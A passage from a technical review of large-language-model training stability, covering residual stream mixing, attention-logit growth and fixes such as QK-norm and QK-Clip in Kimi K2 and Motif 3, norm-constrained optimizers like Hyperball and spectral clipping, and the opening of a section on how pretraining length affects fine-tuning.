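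| Four streams, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |

Unconstrained mixing lowers the loss by 0.003 compared with no mixing, and the doubly stochastic constraint removes most of that gain. The result also helps interpret Zhao and colleagues' 41%. Removing the early mixers harms a model that has come to depend on them, but a model trained without mixers performs about as well as one trained with them.

Xie and colleagues had reached a different conclusion from their own test of the parts, in which the mixers provided 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027. But they added the mixers before the learned read and write weights. Zhang and colleagues found that either part alone performs about as well as mHC, so whichever part is added first accounts for most of the measured reduction.

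Their own design, SimpleHC, has no mixers, so the skip path is again an exact identity for every stream. Its gain is one in both directions at any depth, and no Sinkhorn-Knopp error accumulates. SimpleHC also computes the read and write weights for four successive layers at once, which halves memory traffic compared with an optimized mHC. It added 2.4% to training time at the largest scale tested, and it performed about as well as mHC in 30-billion-parameter models. Tencent's Hy4-preview also uses four streams without mixing, according to Zhao and colleagues, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four branches with input-dependent gates.

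## Kimi K2 and the growth of attention scores during training

mHC limits how much the residual connections amplify a signal, but it has no control over the attention logits inside a block. Each logit is the product of a query and a key, and training can lengthen both. In OLMo 2, the logits start with a standard deviation of about 1. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI was preparing to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, the largest logits in a smaller test model passed 1,000.

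### Why logits grow and what they damage

The size of a logit has an upper limit that depends on both weight matrices:

$$|s_{ij}| = \frac{|q_i \cdot k_j|}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\le\; \frac{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\le\; \frac{\|W_Q\|_2\,\|W_K\|_2\,\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

For a matrix, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The normalization layer before attention keeps the inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ at a fixed size, apart from its gains, so large logits come mainly from large query and key matrices. Doubling both matrices quadruples every logit. In a head with 128 dimensions, a logit can be at most 11.3 if the entries of the queries and keys have a root mean square of 1. The limit rises to 102 at a root mean square of 3, and to 1,131 at 10.

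The growth can also accelerate. If one training step changes the queries by $\Delta Q$ and the keys by $\Delta K$, the logits change by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{Q\,\Delta K^\top + \Delta Q\,K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Anson and Aitchison (2025) point out in *Controlling changes to attention logits* that large queries amplify changes to the keys, and large keys amplify changes to the queries. AdamW and Muon take steps of roughly constant size, so once queries and keys are ten times longer, the same step changes the logits ten times as much.

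Large logits also saturate the softmax, so almost no gradient reaches the queries and keys. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight $a_{ij}$, the gradient that reaches the logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_m a_{im}\,g_{im}\Big).$$

When one position gets almost all the attention, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel for that position, and $a_{ij} \approx 0$ for the others.

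A head that gets almost no gradient through the softmax for most tokens can still be unstable for the few where two positions are nearly tied for the highest logit. The softmax is not saturated there, and the gradient to the query is multiplied by the difference between two very long keys. If the logits are near 1,000, changing the query by 1% can shift one of them by 10, which is enough to move nearly all the attention from one token to another.

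Rounding makes this worse. Between 512 and 1,024, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4. Storing a logit in this format can shift it by up to 2, which changes that position's attention relative to the others by a factor of up to about 7. Most attention software keeps the logits in higher precision, but often computes them from queries and keys stored in bfloat16.

### Google's vision transformer

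Google researchers ran into this problem while building a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The largest dense vision transformer at the time had 4 billion parameters. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report that the loss diverged after a few thousand steps in models with around 8 billion parameters. The attention logits had become extremely large, and each patch attended almost entirely to one other patch. Training caused this entropy collapse, though random weights can also cause it at initialization.

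"Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" addressed the growth of attention scores with QK-norm, which applies LayerNorm to the queries and keys before taking their dot product. With this change, an 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged, and the full 22-billion-parameter model was trained for 177,000 steps.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) studies the same failure in smaller models and suggests that it happens because the logits depend quadratically on the weight norms. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model could train at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the peak rate of OLMo 2 7B.

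Attention scores can also grow rapidly in small models. *QUEST* (2026) describes a training run of an ordinary ViT-Base, a vision transformer with under 100 million parameters, which crashed after about 20,000 steps. The largest attention logits rose rapidly, along with the norms of the corresponding queries and keys. A version that normalized only the keys did not crash, and its query norms also stayed stable.

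### Kimi K2's test run

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon because, in its earlier experiments, models trained with Muon had learned more from the same amount of data than models trained with AdamW. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, first used plain Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. The model's largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000. They write that logits this high usually lead to large loss spikes and occasionally to divergence, but they don't say whether this run diverged.

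Bai and colleagues saw exploding logits more often with Muon than with AdamW. A typical AdamW update acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest, while a Muon update acts about equally in all of them. They hypothesize that this makes a Muon update more likely to line up with a direction in which the weight matrix is already strong, so that the matrix's singular value in that direction keeps growing. Attention multiplies two such matrices, which can compound the growth. As evidence, they cite a 16-billion-parameter model whose weights were spread over more directions when trained with Muon than with Adam. This supports the first part of the argument, but it does not measure how often updates and weights line up.

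Two existing remedies did not suit Kimi K2. Soft-capping limits each logit to a fixed range just before the softmax, but the query-key products can keep growing before the cap is applied. QK-norm seemed incompatible with K2's attention, which stores keys in compressed form.

### The QK-Clip rule

Bai and colleagues instead shrink the weights of any head whose logits get too large. During the forward pass, the software records each head's largest logit in the batch, $S_{\max}$. After the optimizer step, if $S_{\max}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip rescales that head:

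$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}, \qquad W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_K.$$

Each logit is linear in both matrices, so scaling each matrix by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ scales the logit by $\gamma$. The clip takes effect in the next step and leaves the current forward and backward passes unchanged. It scales each head separately because only a small share of heads have exploding logits.

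In K2, each query and key has a content part and a rotary part, which encodes the token's position, and all heads in a layer share the same rotary key. Shrinking that key would affect every head in the layer, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and instead multiplies the rotary query weights by the full $\gamma$.

Suppose a head's largest logit is 400, with 300 from the content part and 100 from the rotary part. With $\tau = 100$, $\gamma$ is 0.25. The clip halves the content weights of both the queries and the keys, which reduces 300 to 75. It also cuts the rotary query weights to a quarter, which reduces 100 to 25 and brings the total to 100.

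A clip this large would noticeably change what the head does, because it shrinks all of the head's logits, not just the largest. If two competing positions have logits that differ by 4, the leading one gets 98% of the attention. After the clip, the difference is 1 and the leading position's share is 73%. A head that has only just crossed the threshold is corrected much less. If its largest logit is 101, each matrix shrinks by 0.5%.

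### The full run

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with $\tau = 100$. The largest logits rose quickly to 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, then fell to a lower, stable range. During the first 70,000 steps, QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904. It had no effect after that. The loss never spiked during training.

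Bai and colleagues do not explain why the logits came down, but weight decay may be the reason. With K2's learning rate of 0.0002 and weight decay of 0.1, decay alone shrinks a matrix to 37% of its size in 50,000 steps. It shrinks the product of two matrices by the same factor in 25,000 steps. A falling learning rate can't be the reason, because the learning rate was still constant when clipping stopped.

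Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without clipping, so nobody knows whether that run would have failed. The developers did test whether clipping does harm, by training two models with 3 billion parameters each, one with plain Muon and one with clipping at an aggressive threshold of 30. The loss curves were nearly identical, and the clipped model did not score significantly worse on later tests.

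### What QK-norm and clipping leave free

QK-norm acts in every forward pass, regardless of the size of the logits. With RMSNorm and all gains set to one, every query and key has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, or 11.3 in a head with 128 dimensions. The query and key matrices become scale-invariant, so their norms can grow without enlarging the logits.

The learned gains can still raise the limit, and a model may need a higher limit for long texts. If one token has a logit of 11.3 and all others have zero, that token gets 95% of the attention in a text of 4,096 tokens but only 38% in a text of 131,072 tokens. Doubling the gains on both queries and keys raises the limit to 45.

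QK-Clip leaves a head unchanged until its largest logit passes the threshold, so it doesn't restrict how sharply the head attends below that point. It also preserves differences in query length, which QK-norm removes and which can carry information, such as how narrowly a token should attend. However, clipping responds only to logits in the current batch. It doesn't limit the query and key weight matrices separately, so both can keep growing in directions that don't produce large logits.

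Many models use QK-norm. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 both do, and that QK-norm reduced sharp loss spikes and slightly improved accuracy in the vision transformers tested.

### QK-norm with compressed keys

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. For long texts, this cache takes up a lot of memory. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced and Kimi K2 also uses, stores one short vector $c$ per token instead. A matrix $U$ for each head could expand it into the content key $k = Uc$, but the model never has to do this for stored tokens, because

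$$q \cdot (Uc) = (U^\top q) \cdot c.$$

It transforms the current query once and compares the result directly with the short vectors.

QK-norm appears to break this shortcut, because it has to divide each key by its root mean square, and computing that requires the full key. In June 2026, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, showed that the full key is needed only once. With $\gamma$ now standing for the gains on the keys and $\rho$ for the root mean square of $Uc$, the normalized product is

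$$q \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot (Uc)}{\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\big(U^\top(\gamma \odot q)\big) \cdot c.$$

The gains are the same for every token, so the model can apply them to the query. Only $\rho$, a single number, depends on the stored token. The model computes the full key when the token first arrives, saves $1/\rho$ and discards the key.

For example, if the full key is (3, 4), then $\rho$ is 3.54 and the normalized key is (0.85, 1.13). For a query of (2, 0), the dot product with the full key is 6, and dividing by 3.54 gives 1.70, the same as the dot product with the normalized key. Han and colleagues normalize the rotary parts separately, in the ordinary way, because the cache stores the rotary key in full.

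In a layer as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, the extra numbers enlarged the cache by 2.8% and slowed generation by less than 2%, for texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The objection to using QK-norm with MLA was therefore about implementation.

Han and colleagues also compared QK-norm with clipping in MLA models with 400 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The QK-norm model had a lower training loss throughout and averaged 46.3% on eight tasks, compared with 44.8% for the clipped model. When they raised the learning rate to 0.02 as a stress test, the clipped model diverged at step 884, while the QK-norm model kept learning.

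Anson and Aitchison had found a similar pattern in models with about a billion parameters, trained with Muon for 5,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, all the methods performed about equally well. At 0.003, clipping did worse than the others, especially with MLA, and at 0.03 it was unstable. Kimi K2's peak rate of 0.0002 is slightly below the lowest rate they tested, though versions of Muon scale their updates differently, so the rates may not be directly comparable. These results suggest that clipping works at moderate learning rates but does not stabilize training as well as QK-norm at high ones. Both comparisons used models much smaller than K2.

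Anson and Aitchison's method controls how fast the logits change instead of how large they are. It makes the learning rate of each query matrix inversely proportional to the norm of the matching key matrix, and vice versa. With standard attention, this performed slightly worse than QK-norm but made training about 10% faster. With MLA, it performed best among the methods they considered practical. They excluded QK-norm from that group because of the cache. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proposes another replacement for QK-norm, QK-MAP, and proves that it keeps the logits bounded.

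### How clipping drove Motif 3's keys toward zero

In August 2026, the Korean company Motif Technologies reported that the standard clip can destroy the weights it is meant to control. Its model, described in *Motif 3* (2026), has 314 billion parameters and, like K2, was trained with Muon and uses compressed keys. Each head in K2 has its own content keys, but the 80 query heads in Motif's model share 16 sets of keys, five heads to a set.

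In preliminary experiments with the equal split, repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights toward zero faster than training could restore them. The developers attribute this to five query heads sharing each set of keys. The gradients from these heads partly cancel, so the key weights recover more slowly than the query weights. They estimate that with $G$ query heads per set of keys, the recovery is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt{G}$.

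Their fix gives the keys a smaller share of each clip:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{G}}, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \gamma^{\,r}\,W_K, \qquad W_Q \leftarrow \gamma^{\,1-r}\,W_Q.$$

With one query head per key, $r$ is 1/2, which is Moonshot's rule. With five, $r$ is 0.31, so a clip of $\gamma = 0.25$ leaves the keys at 65% of their size and the queries at 38%. Moonshot's rule would leave both at 50%. The product of the two factors is 0.25 under either rule.

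Sharing also means that when the five heads need different clips, the keys take the strongest one. The content logits of a head that needed no clip would then shrink by half under the equal split and by 35% under the new rule. The report says the new rule prevents the collapse, but it gives no measurements of the key norms under either rule. The $\sqrt{G}$ estimate rests on a rough argument about how gradients cancel. Motif 3's developers checked the logits every ten steps, with a threshold of 100 in the main run and 200 when they extended the model to texts of 256,000 tokens.

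Clipping can also interfere with other parts of training that track the weights. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) fine-tunes a model, the student, using a second copy, the teacher, and replaces Muon's momentum with the difference between their weights. Clipping only the student's weights creates a difference unrelated to learning. After the first clip, which applied a factor of 0.90 to a single head, the average size of the student-teacher difference across the model was 12% larger than in an unclipped run. Applying the same clip to the teacher removed the problem. Without any clipping, the largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value, so this kind of fine-tuning did not need QK-Clip.

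### Which responses rescue a failing run

The comparisons so far applied each method from the start of training. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), who did not develop mHC, instead waited until a run was about to fail and then tried different responses at the same step (*One QK Channel, Many Sources*). They trained GPT-2-sized models with a deliberate fault, an attention routine that keeps its running totals in bfloat16. The rounding errors tend to keep the same sign from step to step, so their effects build up in the query matrices. All six runs with this fault collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400.

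Every 50 steps, the software took the largest logit of each query, averaged these values within each layer, and recorded the highest layer average. A response began once this number passed 30. With one random seed, it rose from 18 at step 600 to 306 at step 650, so there was little warning. The table shows the results for four seeds.

| Response | Runs restored |
|---|---|
| QK-norm | 4 of 4 |
| Shortening queries and keys to keep logits within 30 | 4 of 4 |
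| Smooth cap on logits at 30 | 4 of 4 |
| The same cap, without its effect on the gradient | 0 of 4 |
| Changing how the softmax rounds | 0 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 |

The second response resembles QK-Clip but shortens the vectors in the forward pass instead of shrinking the weights. In separate tests, neither cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value nor returning to an earlier checkpoint and reshuffling the data prevented divergence.

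Comparing the two caps is the most informative, because they feed identical logits to the softmax and differ only in the gradient they pass back. The smooth cap replaces a logit $s$ with $30\tanh(s/30)$, so a raw logit of 90 becomes 29.9 and only 1% of the gradient passes back through the cap. The other cap passes back the full gradient, and all four of its runs collapsed. Limiting the logits in the forward pass was therefore not enough, and the cap also had to weaken the gradient that was lengthening the queries and keys. The weak gradient stopped the runaway growth here, although it is harmful when a head still has something to learn.

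The weights kept growing after a run was rescued. In runs of 60,000 steps with QK-norm, the largest spectral norm of a query matrix reached 46.5, well above values at which unprotected runs had collapsed, and the loss stayed healthy. A large spectral norm under QK-norm therefore does not by itself indicate that a run is in danger of collapsing.

Xie and colleagues also tested what drives the growth, using a different fault that rounds the weight gradients to four bits. They removed from each update the part that lay along the three strongest directions of the current query and key matrices. The spectral norm of the query matrices then stayed below 16, and none of the four runs collapsed. When they removed an equally large part in other directions instead, the norm rose to between 237 and 491. This supports Bai and colleagues' idea that logits explode when updates line up with directions that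 are already strong. But these runs used AdamW, so this can happen without Muon.

These models had at most about 350 million parameters, and the main runs used no weight decay, which would have limited the growth of the norms. Large logits also do not always lead to collapse, since in a run without any fault, the same measure passed 30 and training continued normally. But switching on QK-norm at that point lowered the final training loss from 3.58 to 3.35, almost the same loss as when it was used from the start.

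## Hyperball, an optimizer that holds weight norms fixed

QK-norm and QK-Clip act only on the queries and keys, so the size of every other weight matrix still depends on weight decay. Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues published in June 2026, gives every attention and MLP matrix a fixed Frobenius norm instead. It restores this norm after every step, whereas under weight decay a matrix's norm drifts toward equilibrium over thousands of steps. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) describes this as replacing a soft constraint with a hard one.

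### One step of the algorithm

Hyperball wraps around an existing optimizer, usually Adam or Muon (the combinations are called AdamH and MuonH). Before training, the software draws each matrix at random and records its Frobenius norm $R$. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The base optimizer computes its usual update $u_t$ from the gradient.
2. Hyperball divides the update by its own norm, which gives $\hat u_t = u_t/\|u_t\|_F$, with length one.
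3. It takes a step of length $\eta R$, giving $\tilde W = W_t - \eta R\,\hat u_t$.
4. It rescales the result to the original norm, $W_{t+1} = R\,\tilde W/\|\tilde W\|_F$.

Suppose a weight matrix has only two entries, $W = (3, 4)$, so its norm is $R = 5$. Let the base update be $(8, -6)$ and the learning rate 0.1. The normalized update is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the step has length $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so $\tilde W = (3, 4) - (0.4, -0.3) = (2.6, 4.3)$. This vector has length 5.02, and rescaling it to length 5 gives $(2.59, 4.28)$. An update of $(800, -600)$ would give the same result, because it has the same direction.

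The weights start and end on a circle of radius 5, so the step only rotates them. When the update is perpendicular to the weights, the tangent of the rotation angle is the step length $\eta R$ divided by the radius $R$, which equals $\eta$. The angle here is 5.7 degrees. For small learning rates, the angle in radians is almost exactly $\eta$. A real matrix has millions of entries, but the weights and the update still span a plane, so the same calculation applies.

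If the update is not perpendicular, the angle also depends on the cosine $c$ between the weights and the update. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, give the general relation, which for Hyperball is

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\eta\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1-\eta c}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = -0.1$, the angle is only 0.6% smaller than with $c = 0$.

Weight decay has almost no effect here, because step 4 undoes the shrinkage. Shrinking $(3, 4)$ by 1% before the step changes the rotation from 5.71 to 5.77 degrees. The developer can therefore tune just the learning rate instead of both settings. The learning rate also acts more directly, because the relative update is proportional to it. At equilibrium under weight decay, the relative update is proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

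### What the gains can absorb

Fixing a matrix's norm could in principle prevent the model from representing some functions. Wen and colleagues point out that a normalization layer in front of the matrix compensates for this, since doubling its gains has the same effect as doubling the matrix. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with larger fixed norms did learn smaller gains. In a 600-million-parameter model, perplexity stayed between 15.30 and 15.33 when the fixed Frobenius norm was varied tenfold.

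However, one set of gains cannot compensate for the fixed norms of every matrix in a block. In a Llama-style MLP, the gains can't set the size of SiLU's input and the size of the MLP's output independently, so fixing the norms removes some freedom.

The gains also limit what Hyperball controls. Wen and colleagues train embeddings and gains with ordinary Adam, because the size of these parameters can carry information. If the gains in front of a matrix double during training, the signal leaving the matrix doubles too, even though the matrix's norm stays fixed. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small language model trained on consumer graphics cards, divides the parameters in a similar way and also trains the output matrix with AdamW.

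### Token savings and an 8-billion-parameter run

Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the usual compute-optimal number of tokens. They calculated that AdamW would need about 10% more tokens to match the loss of Muon with weight decay and 20–30% more to match that of MuonH. MuonH's advantage grew in longer runs. These figures imply that Muon with weight decay would need roughly 9–18% more tokens than MuonH to reach the same loss.

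An 8-billion-parameter model trained with MuonH on 159 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.04 lower than that of a model trained with AdamW. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so better tuning could change the difference. MuonH also differs from AdamW in both using Muon and fixing the weight norms, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other comparisons with Muon found smaller benefits. On a public benchmark that counts the steps a small model needs to reach a loss of about 3.28, MuonH and Muon with weight decay both needed 3,325 steps, although AdamH needed fewer than AdamW (4,875 compared with 5,625). At 1.2 billion parameters, An and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.92 for MuonH and 12.99 for Muon using five random seeds, a difference in loss of about 0.005.

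The choice of base optimizer still matters under Hyperball. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), MuonH reached a lower loss than AdamH at every batch size listed, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.11 as the batch size increased 16-fold.

### Does the learning rate transfer?

If the learning rate is the relative update, the best learning rate should depend little on model size. Wen and colleagues tested this on models of width 128 with 4 to 512 layers, and on 4-layer models with widths from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 for AdamH and MuonH, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay. Neighboring learning rates in their search differed by a factor of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.4$, so the Hyperball optimum moved by at most one grid point.

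*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) disputes the result for depth. The best learning rate for MuonH fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24, though the deeper models were also wider. The paper explains the drop by adding up the changes in all the layers. If a model with $L$ layers multiplies each block's output by $1/\sqrt L$ and every matrix changes by a fraction $\eta$, each block's contribution changes by about $\eta/\sqrt L$. In the worst case, all these changes point the same way and sum to $\eta\sqrt L$, so $\eta$ has to fall as $1/\sqrt L$ to keep the sum constant. From 8 to 24 layers, this predicts a drop from 0.016 to 0.009.

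The two studies used different normalization designs and model shapes, so each result may hold for its own models. MuonH's advantage also depended on the learning rate. When the researchers reused the rate from their smallest model, Muon could match MuonH's loss at the largest budget with 70% of the compute. When they corrected the rate for depth and training length, Muon needed 1.58 times as much compute as MuonH.

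### A learning rate schedule in disguise

MuonH typically has a higher loss than Muon with weight decay early in training and a lower loss later. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the fixed norm leads to better update directions or only changes how fast the weights rotate. They recorded the rotation at every step of a MuonH run, then adjusted Muon's learning rate at each step to produce the same rotation. Muon's loss curve became largely the same as MuonH's. The reverse experiment, in which they matched MuonH's rotation to Muon's, also made the loss curves largely the same.

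Under a constant learning rate, Muon rotated the weights more slowly as their norms grew, while MuonH rotated them at a nearly constant rate. Faster rotation makes the weights bounce more in directions where the loss is steep, which raises the loss early on. It also moves them farther along flatter directions, and this progress shows up in the loss once the learning rate falls and the bouncing stops.

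Hyperball's benefit in these runs therefore came mostly from its effect on the relative update. A developer could get much of that benefit without Hyperball by changing the schedule, though the right schedule would be harder to find. Hyperball also needs a suitable schedule. Xiao and colleagues got MuonH to a loss of 3.28 in 3,150 steps with a steeper schedule, but some steep schedules that helped early in training left MuonH behind Muon at the end.

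### One strong direction

A fixed Frobenius norm limits the spectral norm only loosely. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix whose singular values are all 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10. So does a matrix with one singular value of 8 and 99 of about 0.603, because $8^2 + 99 \times 0.603^2 \approx 100$. Hyperball's constraint therefore allows both if the norm is fixed at 10. On average, both matrices preserve the mean square of inputs in random directions, but the second makes an input along its strongest direction eight times longer. If a query matrix and a key matrix both changed from the first form to the second, the upper limit on the attention logits would rise 64-fold, unless the model used QK-norm.

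The range of spectral norms that Hyperball allows grows with width. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix drawn by Wen and colleagues' rule has a Frobenius norm of about 64 and a spectral norm of about 2. Hyperball would allow the spectral norm to rise to 64.

An and colleagues found no such concentration in their runs, where the ratio of the two norms stayed within a narrow range. This result may not hold for AdamH, because their optimizer orthogonalizes its updates, as Muon does, and AdamW's updates are more concentrated than orthogonalized ones.

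### Fixing the spectral norm instead

The Spectral Sphere Optimizer (SSO) fixes the spectral norm directly. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) set it to $c\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$ for a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs. For any input, the output's root mean square is then at most $c$ times the input's.

At each step, SSO estimates the matrix's largest singular value and the corresponding direction, and rescales the matrix to the chosen spectral norm. It then searches for an orthogonalized update that leaves the largest singular value unchanged to first order. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, activation sizes stayed constant throughout training with SSO and drifted slightly with Muon. With AdamW, the largest attention activations and the typical MLP activations grew to about 100 times their size with SSO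 or Muon.

Under the spectral constraint, the rotation per step is no longer fixed. An and colleagues show that the strongest direction can turn by up to about $\eta R/(R-\sigma_2)$ per step, where $R$ is now the fixed spectral norm and $\sigma_2$ is the second-largest singular value. If $\sigma_2$ is 90% of $R$, this limit is ten times the learning rate.

They compared both constraints and included their own optimizer, MACRO, which removes the part of the momentum that would change the norm and then orthogonalizes the rest. The table gives validation perplexity.

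| Optimizer | Fixed norm | 240M | 600M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | None | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| MuonH | Frobenius | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MuonH, adapted | Spectral | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| SSO | Spectral | 20.59 | 15.32 | – |
| SSO, adapted | Frobenius | 20.98 | 15.33 | – |
| MACRO | Frobenius | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO | Spectral | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

The constrained optimizers beat Muon at every size tested, except for the adapted SSO at 240 million parameters, and neither norm was consistently better. The Frobenius norm is faster to compute because it takes only one pass over the matrix. In An and colleagues' unoptimized implementation, SSO ran at 14% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed, compared with 39% for MACRO with a fixed Frobenius norm. Xie and colleagues developed a faster implementation of SSO.

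Either constraint helped much more when the weights were stored in bfloat16. This format rounds away a change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. Under Muon, the norm of a key matrix grew to about 129 while each update had a norm of about 0.32, or 0.25% of that, so many changes were rounded away. Weight decay made even smaller changes, and rounding removed all of them. Switching from 32-bit storage to bfloat16 raised Muon's loss by 0.94 at 600 million parameters, but MACRO's by only 0.02 with a fixed Frobenius norm and 0.05 with a fixed spectral norm.

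### Clipping the updates

Spectral clipping limits the updates but does not constrain the weights. It lowers every singular value of an update above a threshold to that threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1, an update with singular values 5, 1 and 0.2 becomes one with 1, 1 and 0.2, whereas Muon would make all three equal to 1.

Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, give a bound that connects the updates to the weights. With a constant learning rate and weight decay $\lambda$,

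$$\|W_k\|_2 \le (1-\eta\lambda)^k\,\|W_0\|_2 + \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k}{\lambda}\,\max_{i<k}\|u_i\|_2.$$

The first term shrinks toward zero, so clipping the updates at $D$ eventually limits the spectral norm of the weights to at most $D/\lambda$. If $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10. Without clipping, a 4,096-by-4,096 update with entries of plus or minus one has a spectral norm between 64 and 4,096, depending on the pattern of signs. In models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, clipping lowered the loss for several optimizers, including AdamW, and made the trained weights smaller.

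*MUSEC* (Liu, Wang and Luo, September 2026) measured how large weights can get under Muon by training a 613-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.2, which is high for this setup. Without clipping, the spectral norms of the query, key, value, output and MLP matrices reached 300 to 400. QK-Clip partly limited the query and key norms but left the others high. With either of two forms of spectral clipping, all the norms stayed below 10.

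These runs used weight decay, with $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 1.2 in the settings listed. Since Muon's updates have a spectral norm near one, the bound above would limit the weights' spectral norms to single digits. The training code probably applies decay more weakly than the formula assumes.

The comparison also favors clipping, because the selected threshold at this learning rate was 0.05. This made the largest singular value of a clipped update a twentieth of Muon's, so the clipped runs took much smaller steps at the same nominal learning rate. Smaller steps in the strongest directions don't fully explain the result, because training with a threshold of 1 also converged at a learning rate of 0.5, where Muon diverged, though the loss spiked late in the run. At low learning rates, all the methods reached similar losses.

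### What still varies when norms are fixed

Activations can grow even when no weight matrix does. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports this for MuonH in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small router matrix produces logits that assign tokens to experts. A measure of the size of these logits rose from about 25 to over 190 during training. Weighting the experts differently kept it below 40. In 20-layer models without experts, the MLP outputs spiked in size after about 110 billion tokens, and adding a gate to the attention output prevented the spike.

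Fixing the weight norm removes the gradient growth late in training that Defazio traced to shrinking weights, but the gradient still depends on the loss and on the Jacobians of all the layers above. Hyperball also discards the update's size, so a sudden large gradient can't cause a larger step. That gradient can still dominate the optimizer's running average and turn the next several steps in a bad direction.

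How matrices line up with their inputs, and with each other, remains free as well. Consider

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$P$ and $Q$ both have a Frobenius norm of 2.06 and a spectral norm of 2. Applying $P$ twice stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and shrinks the other to a quarter, while applying $P$ and then $Q$ returns every vector unchanged. Training can change the second matrix applied from $Q$ to $P$ through Hyperball steps that each preserve its Frobenius norm exactly.

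## How pretraining affects later fine-tuning in OLMo and Llama models

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers correct this with more gradient descent, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a score determines which become more likely. Both methods start from the pretrained weights, so the size of those weights could affect how easily developers can correct the model.

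A correction can go badly because the model learns the new behavior poorly (a lack of plasticity) or because it loses earlier abilities while learning.

### Two OLMo-1B checkpoints

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compares checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a first-generation OLMo model with one billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful responses, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. It performed only as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

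Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs, so a single unlucky setting does not explain the drop. When they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images instead, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on this task, but the model lost more of its earlier abilities.

OLMo-7B showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens. In OLMo-1B, the drop began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If this ratio determines when the drop begins, which the study does not test, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at 17.5 trillion tokens, about three times the amount used for Olmo 3 7B.

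The OLMo-1B comparison also confounds the amount of training with the learning rate, because all the checkpoints come from one run in which the learning rate fell over time. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run.

### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

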